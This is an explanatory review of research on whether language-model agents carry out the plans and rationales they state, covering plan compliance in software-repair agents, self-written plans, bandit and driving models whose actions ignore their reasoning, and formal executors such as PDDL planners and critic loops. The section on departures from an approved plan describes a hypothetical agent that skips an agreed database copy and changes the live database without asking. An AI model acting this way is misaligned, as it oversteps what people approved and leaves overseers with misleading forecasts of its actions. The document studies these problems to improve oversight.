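An agent can work from a plan that a developer put in its instructions or one that it wrote itself, but the program that runs the agent enforces neither. The agent may depart from a developer's plan because it learned a different way of working in training. When it departs from its own plan, people who read that plan have been given a wrong forecast of its actions.

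### Plans that developers supply

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied agents that repair software. Their agents used SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. Each task was a fault that someone had reported in a real open-source project. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a plan with four phases:

- Navigation: find and read the relevant files.
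- Reproduction: write a test that fails because of the fault.
- Patch: edit the code.
- Validation: run the test again and write further tests.

The researchers gave four models this plan and seven variants of it. One variant had no plan, two left out a phase, two added one, one changed the order, and one repeated the standard plan every five steps. Including repeats of the standard plan, they ran the models 21,120 times on 497 problems from the SWE-bench Verified collection and 31 harder ones from SWE-bench Pro. A program assigned each action to a phase. On a sample of 320 actions, its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two people.

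Three measures compare a run with its plan. Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan and $S$ the set of phases that occur in the run. To measure order, the researchers note the step at which each planned phase first occurs, and find the largest group of phases whose first occurrences are in the planned order. If that group has $L$ members, then

$$\text{phase compliance} = \frac{|\Phi \cap S|}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \text{order compliance} = \frac{L}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \text{phase fidelity} = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup S|}.$$

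Phase compliance falls when the agent skips a phase, and phase fidelity falls when it does something not in the plan. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three measures.

In one run, the agent spent steps 1 to 4 writing and revising a reproduction test before it had looked at the project's code. It began to navigate at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. In the order of the plan, the first occurrences are therefore 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing selection from these is 1, 8, 10, so order compliance is 3/4. All four phases occurred, and nothing outside the plan did, so the overall score is

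$$\left(1 \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.91.$$

The agent did not fix the fault. In another failed run, the agent read some files, patched the code and submitted it. Phase compliance was 2/4, and so was order compliance, because a skipped phase cannot be in the right place. The overall score was about 0.63, so skipping a phase lowers the score more than misplacing one.

Only the first occurrence of each phase counts for order, so the agent in the first example could have earned a perfect score by opening one relevant file before it wrote its test. A high score means only that the agent touched each phase in the right order, not that it did the work properly or used what it found.

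### What changing the plan did

With the standard plan, Devstral-small, a coding model, nearly always went through all four phases in order but also did things outside the plan, such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but skipped phases or changed their order, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely.

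Without a plan, all four models repaired fewer faults. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which went through most of the same phases anyway. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1, even though they had followed the plan less closely than the other two.

A plan in the model's context can help an agent even when the agent does not follow it. The plan can make the agent more likely to run a test at some point, even if the agent is unlikely to go through all the phases in order. Without the plan, the DeepSeek models usually read some files, wrote a patch and stopped. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan kept the models' reasoning focused and stopped them from finishing too early. In many runs counted as "not followed", the agent also followed part of the plan, and a single validation step that the plan prompted could have been enough to catch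 a bad patch.

The results of repeating the plan fit this account. When the program repeated the standard plan every five steps, compliance rose in DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same in the other three models, but all four repaired more faults. Liu and colleagues had expected reminders to help because a long run fills the model's context with file contents and error messages, which may weaken the influence of instructions at the start.

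Removing one phase from the plan had less predictable effects. When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini sometimes wrote reproduction tests anyway, but less consistently than when they had no plan. They apparently treated the omission as a reason not to write them, and their success fell notably. Removing validation hurt GPT-5 mini most, because it had used that phase to find and fix its own bad patches.

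Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. Part of their evidence, DeepSeek-R1's losses under the altered plans, is weak. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote its tool calls in the wrong format on 349 problems, and repeated errors of this kind ended the runs. The same thing happened on 413 problems when the researchers only asked for a summary of the changes at the end, which should not have made the repair any harder.

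The summary made hardly any difference to the other three models. The other addition was an instruction to run the project's existing tests at the start and end. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already tended to do this, and their performance fell only slightly. DeepSeek-V3's fell more, possibly because long test reports early in the run led it to try fixing the test environment instead of finding the fault.

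The reordered plan put patching before reproducing the fault. Devstral-small still reproduced the fault first. Its order compliance on the faults it repaired was 0.75, exactly the score for a run that swaps two of the four phases. DeepSeek-V3 often patched straight after navigating, as instructed, and its repairs rose from 191 to 196. The gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues counted only problems on which repeated runs with the standard plan had given the same result.

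Agents that followed the standard plan more closely tended to succeed more often, but the relationship was statistically significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini succeeded slightly less often when it followed the plan more closely, probably because it kept to the plan on the problems that were hardest for it.

### Plans that agents write themselves

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write their own plans. They tested three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four sets of tasks: household chores in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and software repair (SWE-bench Verified). In the condition most like an ordinary agent, the model chose a type of plan, wrote one, and then acted one step at a time with the plan in its prompt.

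A rule-based checker compared each plan with the actions that followed. It ignored plan steps that did not describe an action and allowed extra actions between steps. A run counted as keeping to the plan only if every remaining step had a matching action, in the declared order. These are the percentages of runs that did so, with the range across the three models:

| Tasks | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
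|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 53.3–91.7 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6 | 62.4–73.3 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 | 4.2–11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4 | 33.3–47.9 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 | 0–3.6 |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9 | 65.9–84.5 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 | 5.4–32.5 |

The abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma-4-26B's 12.1% on software repair. Some cells for very short and very long plans contain few runs.

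Longer plans would fail this test more often even if agents were equally reliable at every step, because a single missing step fails the plan. If an agent had an 85% chance of carrying out each step in its place, it would follow 61% of three-step plans, 44% of five-step plans and 20% of ten-step plans. The Mind2Web figures fall at roughly this rate. The ALFWorld figures fall faster, so something else probably contributes there. Longer plans may go with harder tasks, and the agents had at most 24 actions to finish.

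The checker is also imprecise. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71% of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35 between the two people and 0.31 and 0.34 between the checker and each of them. The checker therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but none of these figures is high, because reasonable people could disagree about whether an agent followed its plan. In one run, the plan was to find a pillow, put it on the sofa, then find a second pillow and do the same. The agent tried to pick up both pillows at once, carried one to the sofa and went back for the other.

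The type of plan allowed some departures. Oota and colleagues define a sequential plan as one that the agent may revise as results come in. DeepSeek-V4 chose this type for most ALFWorld tasks, but the checker still expected every original step. Departures from fixed plans, which by definition do not change once execution starts, are more telling. On Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6-35B followed only 26–30% of their fixed plans.

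### What enforcing the structure adds

Oota and colleagues then built four executors, one for each type of plan, and a simple program that sends each task to the executor for the plan type the model chose.

- The fixed-plan executor takes a complete plan and goes through its steps in order, without changing it.
- The sequential executor performs one step, looks at the result and may revise the remaining steps.
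- The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals, hands them to separate workers and combines the results.
- The search executor writes up to four alternative plans, tries each one from a fresh start, and has a language model judge which attempt went best.

These programs guarantee the order of the steps, but a language model still chooses the actions that carry out a step such as "take the mug from the countertop". The programs therefore guarantee less than an executor that runs a plan written in a formal language.

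The headline result is that DeepSeek-V4's success on ALFWorld rose from 48% with the plan in its prompt to 92% with an executor. The higher figure belongs to the search executor, which made 3.3 attempts per task on average, while the agent with the plan in its prompt made one. These are the success rates on ALFWorld when every task went to the same executor:

| Method | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
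|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 53.5% | 11.2% |
| Plan in the prompt only | 48.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| Fixed-plan executor | 55.6% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Sequential executor | 63.3% | 66.2% | 55.0% |
| Hierarchical executor | 84.0% | 71.4% | 60.0% |
| Search executor | 91.8% | 79.6% | 49.5% |

The fixed-plan executor is the closest test of enforcement alone, because it adds little besides requiring the agent to follow the steps. It raised success by about 8 points in DeepSeek-V4 and 1 point in Qwen3.6-35B. Gemma-4-26B gained 36 points, but some other feature of the executor may have helped, because the model performed very poorly in the ordinary loop even without a plan. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded less often with the fixed-plan executor (37.2%) than with a plan in its prompt (47.2%). The comparison is imperfect because the agents with a plan in their prompt had mostly chosen other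 types of plan.

Most of DeepSeek-V4's improvement therefore came from revising the plan, dividing up the task or trying several plans. Extra attempts cannot explain all of it. When Oota and colleagues ran the agent three times on each task without a plan and had the same judge choose the best attempt, it succeeded on 52.6% of tasks. It would have succeeded on 60.0% if the judge had always recognised a successful attempt. The hierarchical executor reached 84.0% without starting again, although it called the model more often than the ordinary loop did. The search executor also needs an environment that it can reset, which is easy in a simulation but not possible after actions such as sending an email.

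Even with an executor, a plan can poorly predict what the agent will do, because the run may end before the plan does. On ALFWorld, the fixed-plan executor finished the whole plan on 54–73% of tasks and the hierarchical executor on 30–41%. On software repair, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged nearly 14 steps, and the agent completed about two of them. It completed the entire plan on only 0.5% of problems, yet it repaired 44.2% of the faults with this executor, more than with any other executor. A reader of one of these plans could tell the order in which the agent would attempt the steps, but little about how far it would get.

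How good a plan looked was a poor guide to whether it would succeed. Another language model rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. DeepSeek-V4's sequential plans averaged 2.84 and succeeded 64% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. Plans in the prompt also averaged 2.84 but succeeded only 48% of the time. Within each method, the correlation between a plan's rating and success on the task was at most 0.18. Most average ratings were close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a strong correlation but also means the judge found little wrong with plans that failed.

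When the models chose which type of plan to use, their choices did no better on any benchmark than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 72.1% of tasks when it chose its own executor for each one. It would have succeeded on 91.8% by always using search.

### Reasons that do not match the next action

An agent can write one thing and do another within a single step. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma2 27B choose between several buttons, each of which gave random rewards around its own unknown average. To do well, a player has to try enough buttons to find a good one. A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that is larger the less often the player has pressed it. The player then presses the button with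 the highest score.

At every turn, the researchers told the model to write out this algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. They ran 64 games of 50 turns. In 87% of the rationales, the model correctly identified the button with the highest value. Even when the rationale was correct, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made what Schmied and colleagues call the greedy choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried. (Their introduction puts this share at 64%.)

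By these definitions, the greedy choice differs from the correct one only when the best button is one the model has never pressed. The model would work out that it should try a new button, then press one it had already tried. Someone reading the rationale would have predicted the wrong button most of the time, even though the reasoning was correct.

When the researchers made the model try every button once at the start, it almost matched the UCB algorithm. The model could choose well between buttons whose results it knew, and the rule removed the decision where its actions had not followed its calculations. Gemma2 27B is a medium-sized model from 2024, and the researchers did not test the largest models of the time.

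Driving models allow a more physical test because they output a path for the car. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 recorded driving situations. The model received camera images and text giving the car's speed, recent movements and route. It then wrote an analysis of the scene, stated a decision, and gave the car's path for the next few seconds.

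To test whether the path depended on the stated decision, the researchers replaced that decision with an incompatible one from another situation and let the model continue. The planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39 out of 100. A model trained to give the path without any reasoning scored 92.58, and one trained with neither reasoning nor images scored 92.92. Removing the text about speed, movements and route lowered the score to 54.56. The model had apparently learned to extend the car's current motion, which is usually a good guide to where a car will be three seconds later.

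In a further test, Song and colleagues mirrored the car's recorded sideways movements, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but left the images unchanged. In every case they inspected, the model's reasoning correctly supported one turn, but the path it then gave took the other. This is stronger evidence than the test with the replaced decision, because in that test the original analysis of the scene was still in the text and could have led the model back to the correct path.

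The training data may explain much of the result. Another language model, GPT-4.1, wrote the example analyses to explain the path that the human driver had already taken. The driving model therefore learned to imitate post-hoc rationales and, separately, to predict paths. Nothing in this training required it to base its paths on the rationales. Later rewarding the model for accurate paths did not help either.

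*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 13 models answered questions about what would make the car behave differently and how well they predicted its path. The correlation between a model's accuracy on the questions and the error in its paths was −0.1, and the paper concluded that language and motor planning are decoupled. With only 13 models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also cannot show whether any one of them uses its own reasoning. To test that, the researchers replaced some models' reasoning with text that called for conflicting behaviour. One model's path never changed, and another's did not change as long as it could see the images. This test used a single scene, so it adds only a little support to Song and colleagues' finding.

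*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) describes a similar test as an audit of agents, but the test measures answers and involves no actions. One model contradicts the first step of GPT-4o's reasoning, GPT-4o rewrites the rest, and another model judges whether the final answer means the same as before. The answer kept its meaning in 92% of cases for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, GPT-4o gave essentially its original answer even after being made to start from the claim that humans do not cause global warming. The exact figures deserve little weight because the paper describes 500 questions but bases its overall rate of 77% on 30 audited texts, too few to have produced the three separate percentages.

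Khanzadeh calls an unchanged answer a violation and concludes that the reasoning was theatre, but also observes that the model often detected the contradiction in later steps and reverted to its prior knowledge. As in the earlier mistake tests, an unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model ignored its written reasoning. The low rate for mathematics also fits those tests.

### Departures from an approved plan

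An agent that never departed from its plan would perform worse. Liu and colleagues found that their models repaired some faults only when they were given no plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write an incorrect reproduction test, and the model then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though it may have remembered the solution from its training data. Had the model followed the plan and realised that its test was wrong, dropping the test would have shown good judgement. GPT-5 mini's habit of skipping reproduction on easy problems also looks sensible where the fault was already clear from the report.

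For these reasons, Liu and colleagues advise against training agents to follow plans as closely as possible. They prefer a program that monitors compliance during a run and, when a departure looks harmful, reminds the agent of the plan or revises the plan. They judge harm by whether the agent repaired the fault, which leaves out one reason people ask for plans.

Suppose an agent proposes to copy a customer database, test a change on the copy and then apply it to the live database. A person agrees, but the agent finds that copying takes too long and applies the change directly to the live database. The change works, and skipping the copy saves time. But the person may have agreed only because of the copy, which would have limited the damage if the change had been faulty. If the agent had instead read two files in the opposite order from the one it announced, nobody would have minded. A measure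 of order does not distinguish these cases, because it does not include what each step was meant to protect.

New information is the best justification for departing from a plan. If the agent discovers that the database already has a recent copy, it can skip the copying step and still keep the protection the person wanted. Shakey's executor skipped steps for similar reasons, but it followed a fixed rule that anyone could have read beforehand. In Schmied and colleagues' game, the model learned nothing between writing down the right button and pressing a different one, so new information can't explain the departure.

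An agent can also revise its plan openly, as the sequential executor does after each step. The new plan predicts the agent's actions better than the old one, but the person who approved the old plan has not agreed to the new one. For approval to be meaningful, the program that runs the agent has to pause and ask the person whenever a revision removes a safeguard or adds an irreversible action. If the agent departs from its plan without revising it, even for a good reason, no revision triggers a pause, and the person finds out from the log of tool calls after the live database has changed.

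## Can a language model's plan be made the thing that is executed?

An ordinary agent can state one plan and carry out another because the program that runs it acts only on tool calls. Researchers have prevented this in arithmetic, logic puzzles, robot control and planning problems by having the model write in a formal language and giving that text to an executor. In some designs the model writes every step, and in others it only describes the problem and a planner finds the steps.

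### Counting apples

A shop has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. To work out how many it has now, a model could write this program in Python, a common programming language:

```
apples = 23
used = 20
bought = 6
left = apples - used + bought
print(left)
```

The interpreter, the program that runs Python code, computes 23 − 20 + 6 and prints 9. If someone changes the 6 to 8, it must print 11. As with the robot's plan, no experiment is needed to know this, because the interpreter follows fixed rules and never receives the question.

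The model could also write a single line, `print(9)`. The output depends on this line as strictly as it does on the longer program. But the line omits the 23, the 20 and the 6, so any calculation took place inside the network, where a reader cannot check it.

A longer program can hide a hard-coded answer. It could list all three quantities, subtract and add them, and still end with `print(9)`. Changing the 6 to 8 would then leave the output at 9. This is easy to detect because rerunning the program with a different input takes a fraction of a second.

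### Programs that calculate

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, had Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, write programs of this kind. The prompt contained a few worked examples without their final answers. Codex wrote a program for the new question, and an interpreter ran it. These are some of the success rates:

| Questions | Answer at once | Chain of thought | Program run by the interpreter |
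|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 19.7% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| The same problems with a large number | 5.0% | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Counting objects of one type | 37.6% | 73.0% | 96.7% |

For the second row, the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the chain of thought was nearly the same as before, so the model had mostly kept its method and got the arithmetic wrong. When they had Codex write the code and also work out its result without an interpreter, it solved only 23.2% of the original problems, so the gain came from running the code, not from writing in Python. Current models solve much harder mathematics in plain text, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but the interpreter still guarantees that the printed number came from the code.

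Variable names don't change how a program runs, but they affect what the model writes. In one comparison, Codex solved 71.8% of problems with meaningful names such as "money_left" and 59.0% with single letters. Adding comments to the single-letter version raised its rate to 69.0%. A comment is a natural-language rationale inside an executable text. It can influence the code the model writes after it, but the interpreter skips it. If a comment says to subtract the used apples but the code adds them, the program will add them.

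Even a program that computes its answer can leave out the difficult part. One example in *PAL* is a question about how many vegetables someone has, given a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges. The program lists the five kinds of vegetable with their quantities and adds them up to get 7. The interpreter does the addition, but the classification of items as vegetables came from the network. A reader can see which items were included, but the program contains no rule for including them.

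*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) used a similar division of labour with more than one formal language. A model translates a question into a chain of symbolic steps, in Python or in Datalog, a language for logical rules, and a separate solver derives the answer. Combined with self-consistency, which means sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer, the method gave the best results at the time on 7 of 10 datasets for models that had seen only a few examples. So making the reasoning executable did not have to reduce accuracy. But when the answer is chosen by vote, each program accounts only for its own vote, not for the final answer.

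*Logic-LM* (2023), which does the same for logic problems, calls its reasoning faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. A correct answer requires a correct formulation, but a faithful account does not, because the solver derives its answer from whatever formulation it receives. A wrong formulation still accurately shows how the system came to answer a different question.

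### Programs that control robots

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to robots. The model receives a command such as "move rightwards until you see the apple" and writes a loop that moves the robot right until the camera detects an apple. A filter rejects any program that imports other code, uses Python's special internal names or runs text as further code. The interpreter runs the programs that pass, with access only to approved functions for seeing and moving.

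Simulated tests with coloured blocks and bowls compared these programs with plans that a model wrote in natural language for a robot with a fixed set of skills. On multi-step tasks whose commands and objects were not in the prompt, the programs succeeded in 80% of trials and the natural-language plans in 64%. On new tasks that needed geometry, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, the programs succeeded in 62%. The natural-language planner could not attempt these tasks because they required exact positions.

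One example in *Code as Policies* closely resembles `print(9)`. Given a list of objects and the phrase "sea-colored block", the model writes code that only returns "blue block". The code runs, but the inference from "sea-colored" to "blue" took place in the network.

In another example, someone asks the robot why it stopped, and the model writes a command that makes the robot say it saw a banana. The executor guarantees that the robot will say this, but not that it is true. Here a reader can confirm it from the previous program, which contained a loop that ended when the camera detected a banana.

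### Leaving the steps to a planner

A model that writes a program still has to work out the steps. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a classical planner to find the steps instead. It uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for planning problems. A domain file defines the actions with their preconditions and effects, like the earlier table of actions for the robot and the door. A problem file lists the objects, the facts true at the start, and the goal.

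A person supplies the domain file and one translated example. GPT-4 then turns the description of a new problem into a problem file, and a planner called Fast Downward searches for a plan for up to 200 seconds. The researchers tried this on 20 problems from each of seven domains. These are the shares for which each method found a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest:

| Task | GPT-4 writes the plan | GPT-4 writes the problem file, a planner finds the plan |
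|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Stacking blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Changing tyres | 15% | 90% |
| Storing crates | 25% | 85% |
| Building towers | 0% | 20% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4's own plans failed mainly because they violated preconditions. The planner's plans cannot violate preconditions, so most of the remaining failures came from faulty problem files. In the floor-tile task, for example, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, so the robots could not reach them. Without a translated example in its prompt, GPT-4 wrote no usable problem file in any of the seven domains.

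At the end, GPT-4 translates the plan back into English. An executor can run the formal plan without the English version, but a person who approves only the English version is relying on a second translation, which could also contain an error.

### Translation errors

Suppose someone asks the robot to push the box into R2 and leave the door closed afterwards, and that the robot has an extra action for closing doors. A model could make several mistakes in the problem file:

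- It leaves "door closed" out of the initial facts. The precondition of "open door" is then missing, and the planner finds no plan.
- It writes "door open" among the initial facts. The planner returns a plan that does not open the door, and the robot gets stuck.
- It leaves "door closed" out of the goal. The planner returns a valid plan, the robot carries it out perfectly, and the door stays open.

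The planner stops at the omitted initial fact but not at the incomplete goal. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists undeclared objects, inconsistent use of the domain's vocabulary and incomplete initial facts as typical errors, and notes that planners and validators reliably expose those that make a problem invalid or unsolvable. These tools cannot expose the incomplete goal, because the file correctly describes a different task.

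*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) studies how often problem files pass such checks without matching the intended task. In the paper's system, a file must parse and use only objects and relations that the domain allows. A planner must then find a plan, VAL must confirm the plan, and a language model must judge that the file matches the description. If a file fails, the model that wrote it gets the error reports and up to two more attempts. Rosa and colleagues call passing every check "operational success".

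A comparison of the generated files with reference files showed that results on the checks can differ substantially from how well the files match the references. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. All three models often passed the checks, but how well their files matched the references varied more, especially for problems with durations or numerical quantities.

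Part of this gap may come from goals that are written differently but mean the same thing. With only two blocks, the goal "A on B" requires the same thing as "A on B and B on the table", but a fact-by-fact comparison counts them as different. Rosa and colleagues could test for equivalent meaning only in domains for which such a test existed. The language model's judgement is also a weak safeguard against misreading the description, because in the main experiments the same model wrote and judged the files and could misread it the same way both times.

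### How accurate translations are now

Translating a goal is the easiest part when someone has already defined the domain. Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models goals that video game testers had written in informal language. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The errors came from ambiguous wording and from things the domain file could not express.

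Long lists of initial facts are harder to translate. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) argues that earlier tests made translation look too robust, because the problems were small and each phrase corresponded to one fact in the file. People usually write more compactly, and a sentence such as "every room except the last has a box" could stand for hundreds of facts. In tests on four domains, accuracy fell when descriptions were compressed in this way. Models did better when they wrote a short program to generate the facts instead of listing them. The tests required an exact match, so they may have understated how many files were correct in meaning.

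*SPAR* (2025) points out that writing the domain file is a more basic problem, because a plan can be no better than the definitions of its actions. In early 2025, *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* tested 20 models and found that some could write missing actions for a domain file. By August 2026, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues had used an agent in *PDDLCoder* to write both the domain and problem files from a description that named the actions but omitted their preconditions and effects. The agent could check the files' syntax, run a planner and have another model look for implausible steps in the resulting plan.

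Laule and colleagues ran each finished plan in a separate simulation whose rules the agent had never seen. They counted a plan as successful only if every action was possible and the final state met the goal. On 106 problems from four domains, with plans of 2 to 557 steps, the agent succeeded on 89.6%. Earlier translation methods, which the researchers adapted for the test, reached at most 45.3%, and models that wrote the plan directly reached 74.5%. Handing the steps to a planner therefore gave worse results than writing the plan directly when the translation was poor.

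The simulation is necessary because a model that writes its own domain file also defines what counts as a valid plan. In one domain, where a robot arm sorts coloured rings on pegs, the generated files often allowed the arm to pull a ring out from under another. The planner would then find a plan that followed those rules but was physically impossible. Outside a benchmark, there may be no accurate simulation to catch this before the robot moves.

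The 89.6% figure is probably not a good estimate for new kinds of task. Three of the four domains are well-known planning problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi, and the models may have seen formal versions of them in training. Another language model also converted each plan into action names the simulation accepted, so the simulation did not run the planner's text exactly as written.

### Plans that have to pass a checker

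A model can also write the plan itself and submit it to a separate program for approval. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed this arrangement. A set of critics examines the plan, and if one finds a fault, a controller sends the criticism back to the model, which tries again. "Hard" critics test correctness, for instance whether every precondition holds or a trip stays within budget. "Soft" critics judge style and preference, and these can be language models.

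With VAL as the critic, the success rate on block-stacking problems reached 82% within 15 rounds, compared with about a third for GPT-4 without feedback. It reached 70% on delivery problems. It reached only about 10% on a version of the block problems with misleading names for the actions and objects, because the model rarely suggested a plan that was close to correct and VAL could not supply one. Still, every plan that came out of the loop was valid by the rules VAL had been given.

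The loop raised the success rate on travel plans to about six times the baseline, with the critics checking budgets and common-sense requirements. GPT-3.5 Turbo's previous success rate was only 0.7%, so a sixfold gain would still leave it at about 4%.

The title's claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds, given the 74.5% in Laule and colleagues' tests, but the case for a separate checker does not depend on that claim. In the experiments that Kambhampati and colleagues cite, GPT-4 did worse at colouring graphs when it criticised its own solutions, because it sometimes rejected correct ones. Newer models are better critics, but their approval is still generated text, whereas VAL computes whether each precondition holds, and anyone can repeat the computation.

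The proposal also makes good use of people's effort, since an expert checks the domain file once and the checker then applies it to every plan. Kambhampati and colleagues prefer this to translating the problem for a planner, partly because critics can check requirements that no single planning language covers. But a plan may pass every critic and still have a fault that none of them was written to detect.

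### Why the model wrote this program

Suppose the apple question comes with a hint that a professor thinks the answer is 49. The model might write `left = apples + used + bought`, and the interpreter would print 49. The hint can affect the output only through the program, but the program doesn't contain it. A reader can see that adding the used apples is wrong, but can't tell from the program whether the model misread the question or looked for a formula that gives the professor's number.

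An executor also holds the system to a rule only while it keeps running the same program. If a model writes a program that rejects loan applicants with incomes below a certain limit, and a bank runs it on everyone, two applicants with the same income get the same decision. If the model writes a new program for each applicant, the limit can change from one to the next. Someone can use the shared program to predict future decisions, but a program written for one applicant explains only that applicant's decision.

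Likewise, in the shop example, changing the 6 to 8 in the program must change the output to 11, but changing it in the question makes the model write a new program, which might use a different formula or contain a new mistake.

### Steps that call a language model

A program can contain a step that sends text to a language model and waits for the reply. In *Code as Policies*, one command is for the robot to keep moving the leftmost block to the right as long as it is the red one. The main program runs a loop that calls a function to find "the left most block". On each call, the function has a language model write another small program, which the interpreter runs.

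A reader of the main program can tell when this happens and how the program will use the result, but not which block the function will return. In this example, the inner program looks up each block's position and picks the leftmost one, so someone who has saved the inner program can check the choice afterwards. For the sea-coloured block, the saved program would contain only the answer.

A step such as "decide whether this customer deserves a refund" is harder to inspect, because the model may reply with a single word. If the program pays the refund whenever that word is "yes", the executor guarantees the payment but not the judgement behind it. The plan can have a precise formal structure while its most important decision is as opaque as any other answer from a language model.

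A program can at least limit the information that reaches such a step. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of systems built around model-written code, describes NormCode, which isolates data between steps and keeps a record of the run that people can inspect. If the refund step receives only the order and the complaint, an instruction elsewhere in the conversation cannot influence it directly. Separate contexts gave the same protection against a user's suggested answer.

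### Requests that do not fit a formal language

Some questions have no agreed formal version. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) calls a problem symbolic if people agree on a natural formal system for it. "12 × 4" is symbolic because everyone would use arithmetic. Many questions about everyday life are not symbolic, because two researchers would write different logical rules for them, and the answer would depend on whose rules were used. The paper treats the difference as a matter of degree. Young similarly notes that Faithful Chain-of-Thought does not extend to open-ended reasoning for which no symbolic translation is feasible.

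Part of a request can also get lost. If someone asks the robot to push the box into R2 quietly, and the domain file contains no facts about noise, the model must either refuse or drop "quietly". If it drops the word, the resulting file still passes every check. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this loss of information among the main weaknesses of solver-based methods, along with the large effects of small translation errors and search times that can grow exponentially with problem size.

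Liang and colleagues ran into the same limit with their robot's functions. No function could detect whether a movement was "bumpy", so no program could respond to a complaint about bumpiness. The system also could not be expected to build a house from blocks, because the prompt contained no examples of three-dimensional structures. A developer can add new functions and facts, but only for requirements that someone has thought of and knows how to measure.

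### When the world changes

A fixed plan is accurate only while its assumptions hold. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) identifies the connection between code and the physical world as the main bottleneck for robot programs, because code consists of discrete symbols while a robot's movements are continuous and partly random. One program in *Code as Policies* moves a drink can slightly to one side. It approaches until the can is in the gripper, closes the gripper, moves it and opens it again. If the can slips out on the way, the executor still follows the program exactly, finishing the move and opening an empty gripper.

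Loops and conditions let a program react to events, but the model has to anticipate each event when it writes the code. Planning languages have an advantage because they declare each action's preconditions and effects, which ordinary Python does not. PLANEX derived its checks from these declarations, so an executor like it would detect that "can in gripper" no longer held and look for an earlier step to repeat. Code-BT, another system in the survey of model-written code, converts the model's program into a behaviour tree, a type of controller that rechecks its conditions while the robot acts. Code-BT also uses feedback from the run to improve the program.

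The system can also write a new plan when something unexpected happens, which helped the agents that Oota and colleagues tested. But each new plan has to be translated again, which can introduce errors, and it replaces one that someone may already have checked.

Programs that read current data are also harder to replay. The apple program prints 9 every time, even after a customer has bought one of the apples. If it reads the current stock from a database instead, its text alone no longer determines the output. Repeating a past run then requires both the program and a log of the values it read.

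## What can people check by reading a plan or a rationale?

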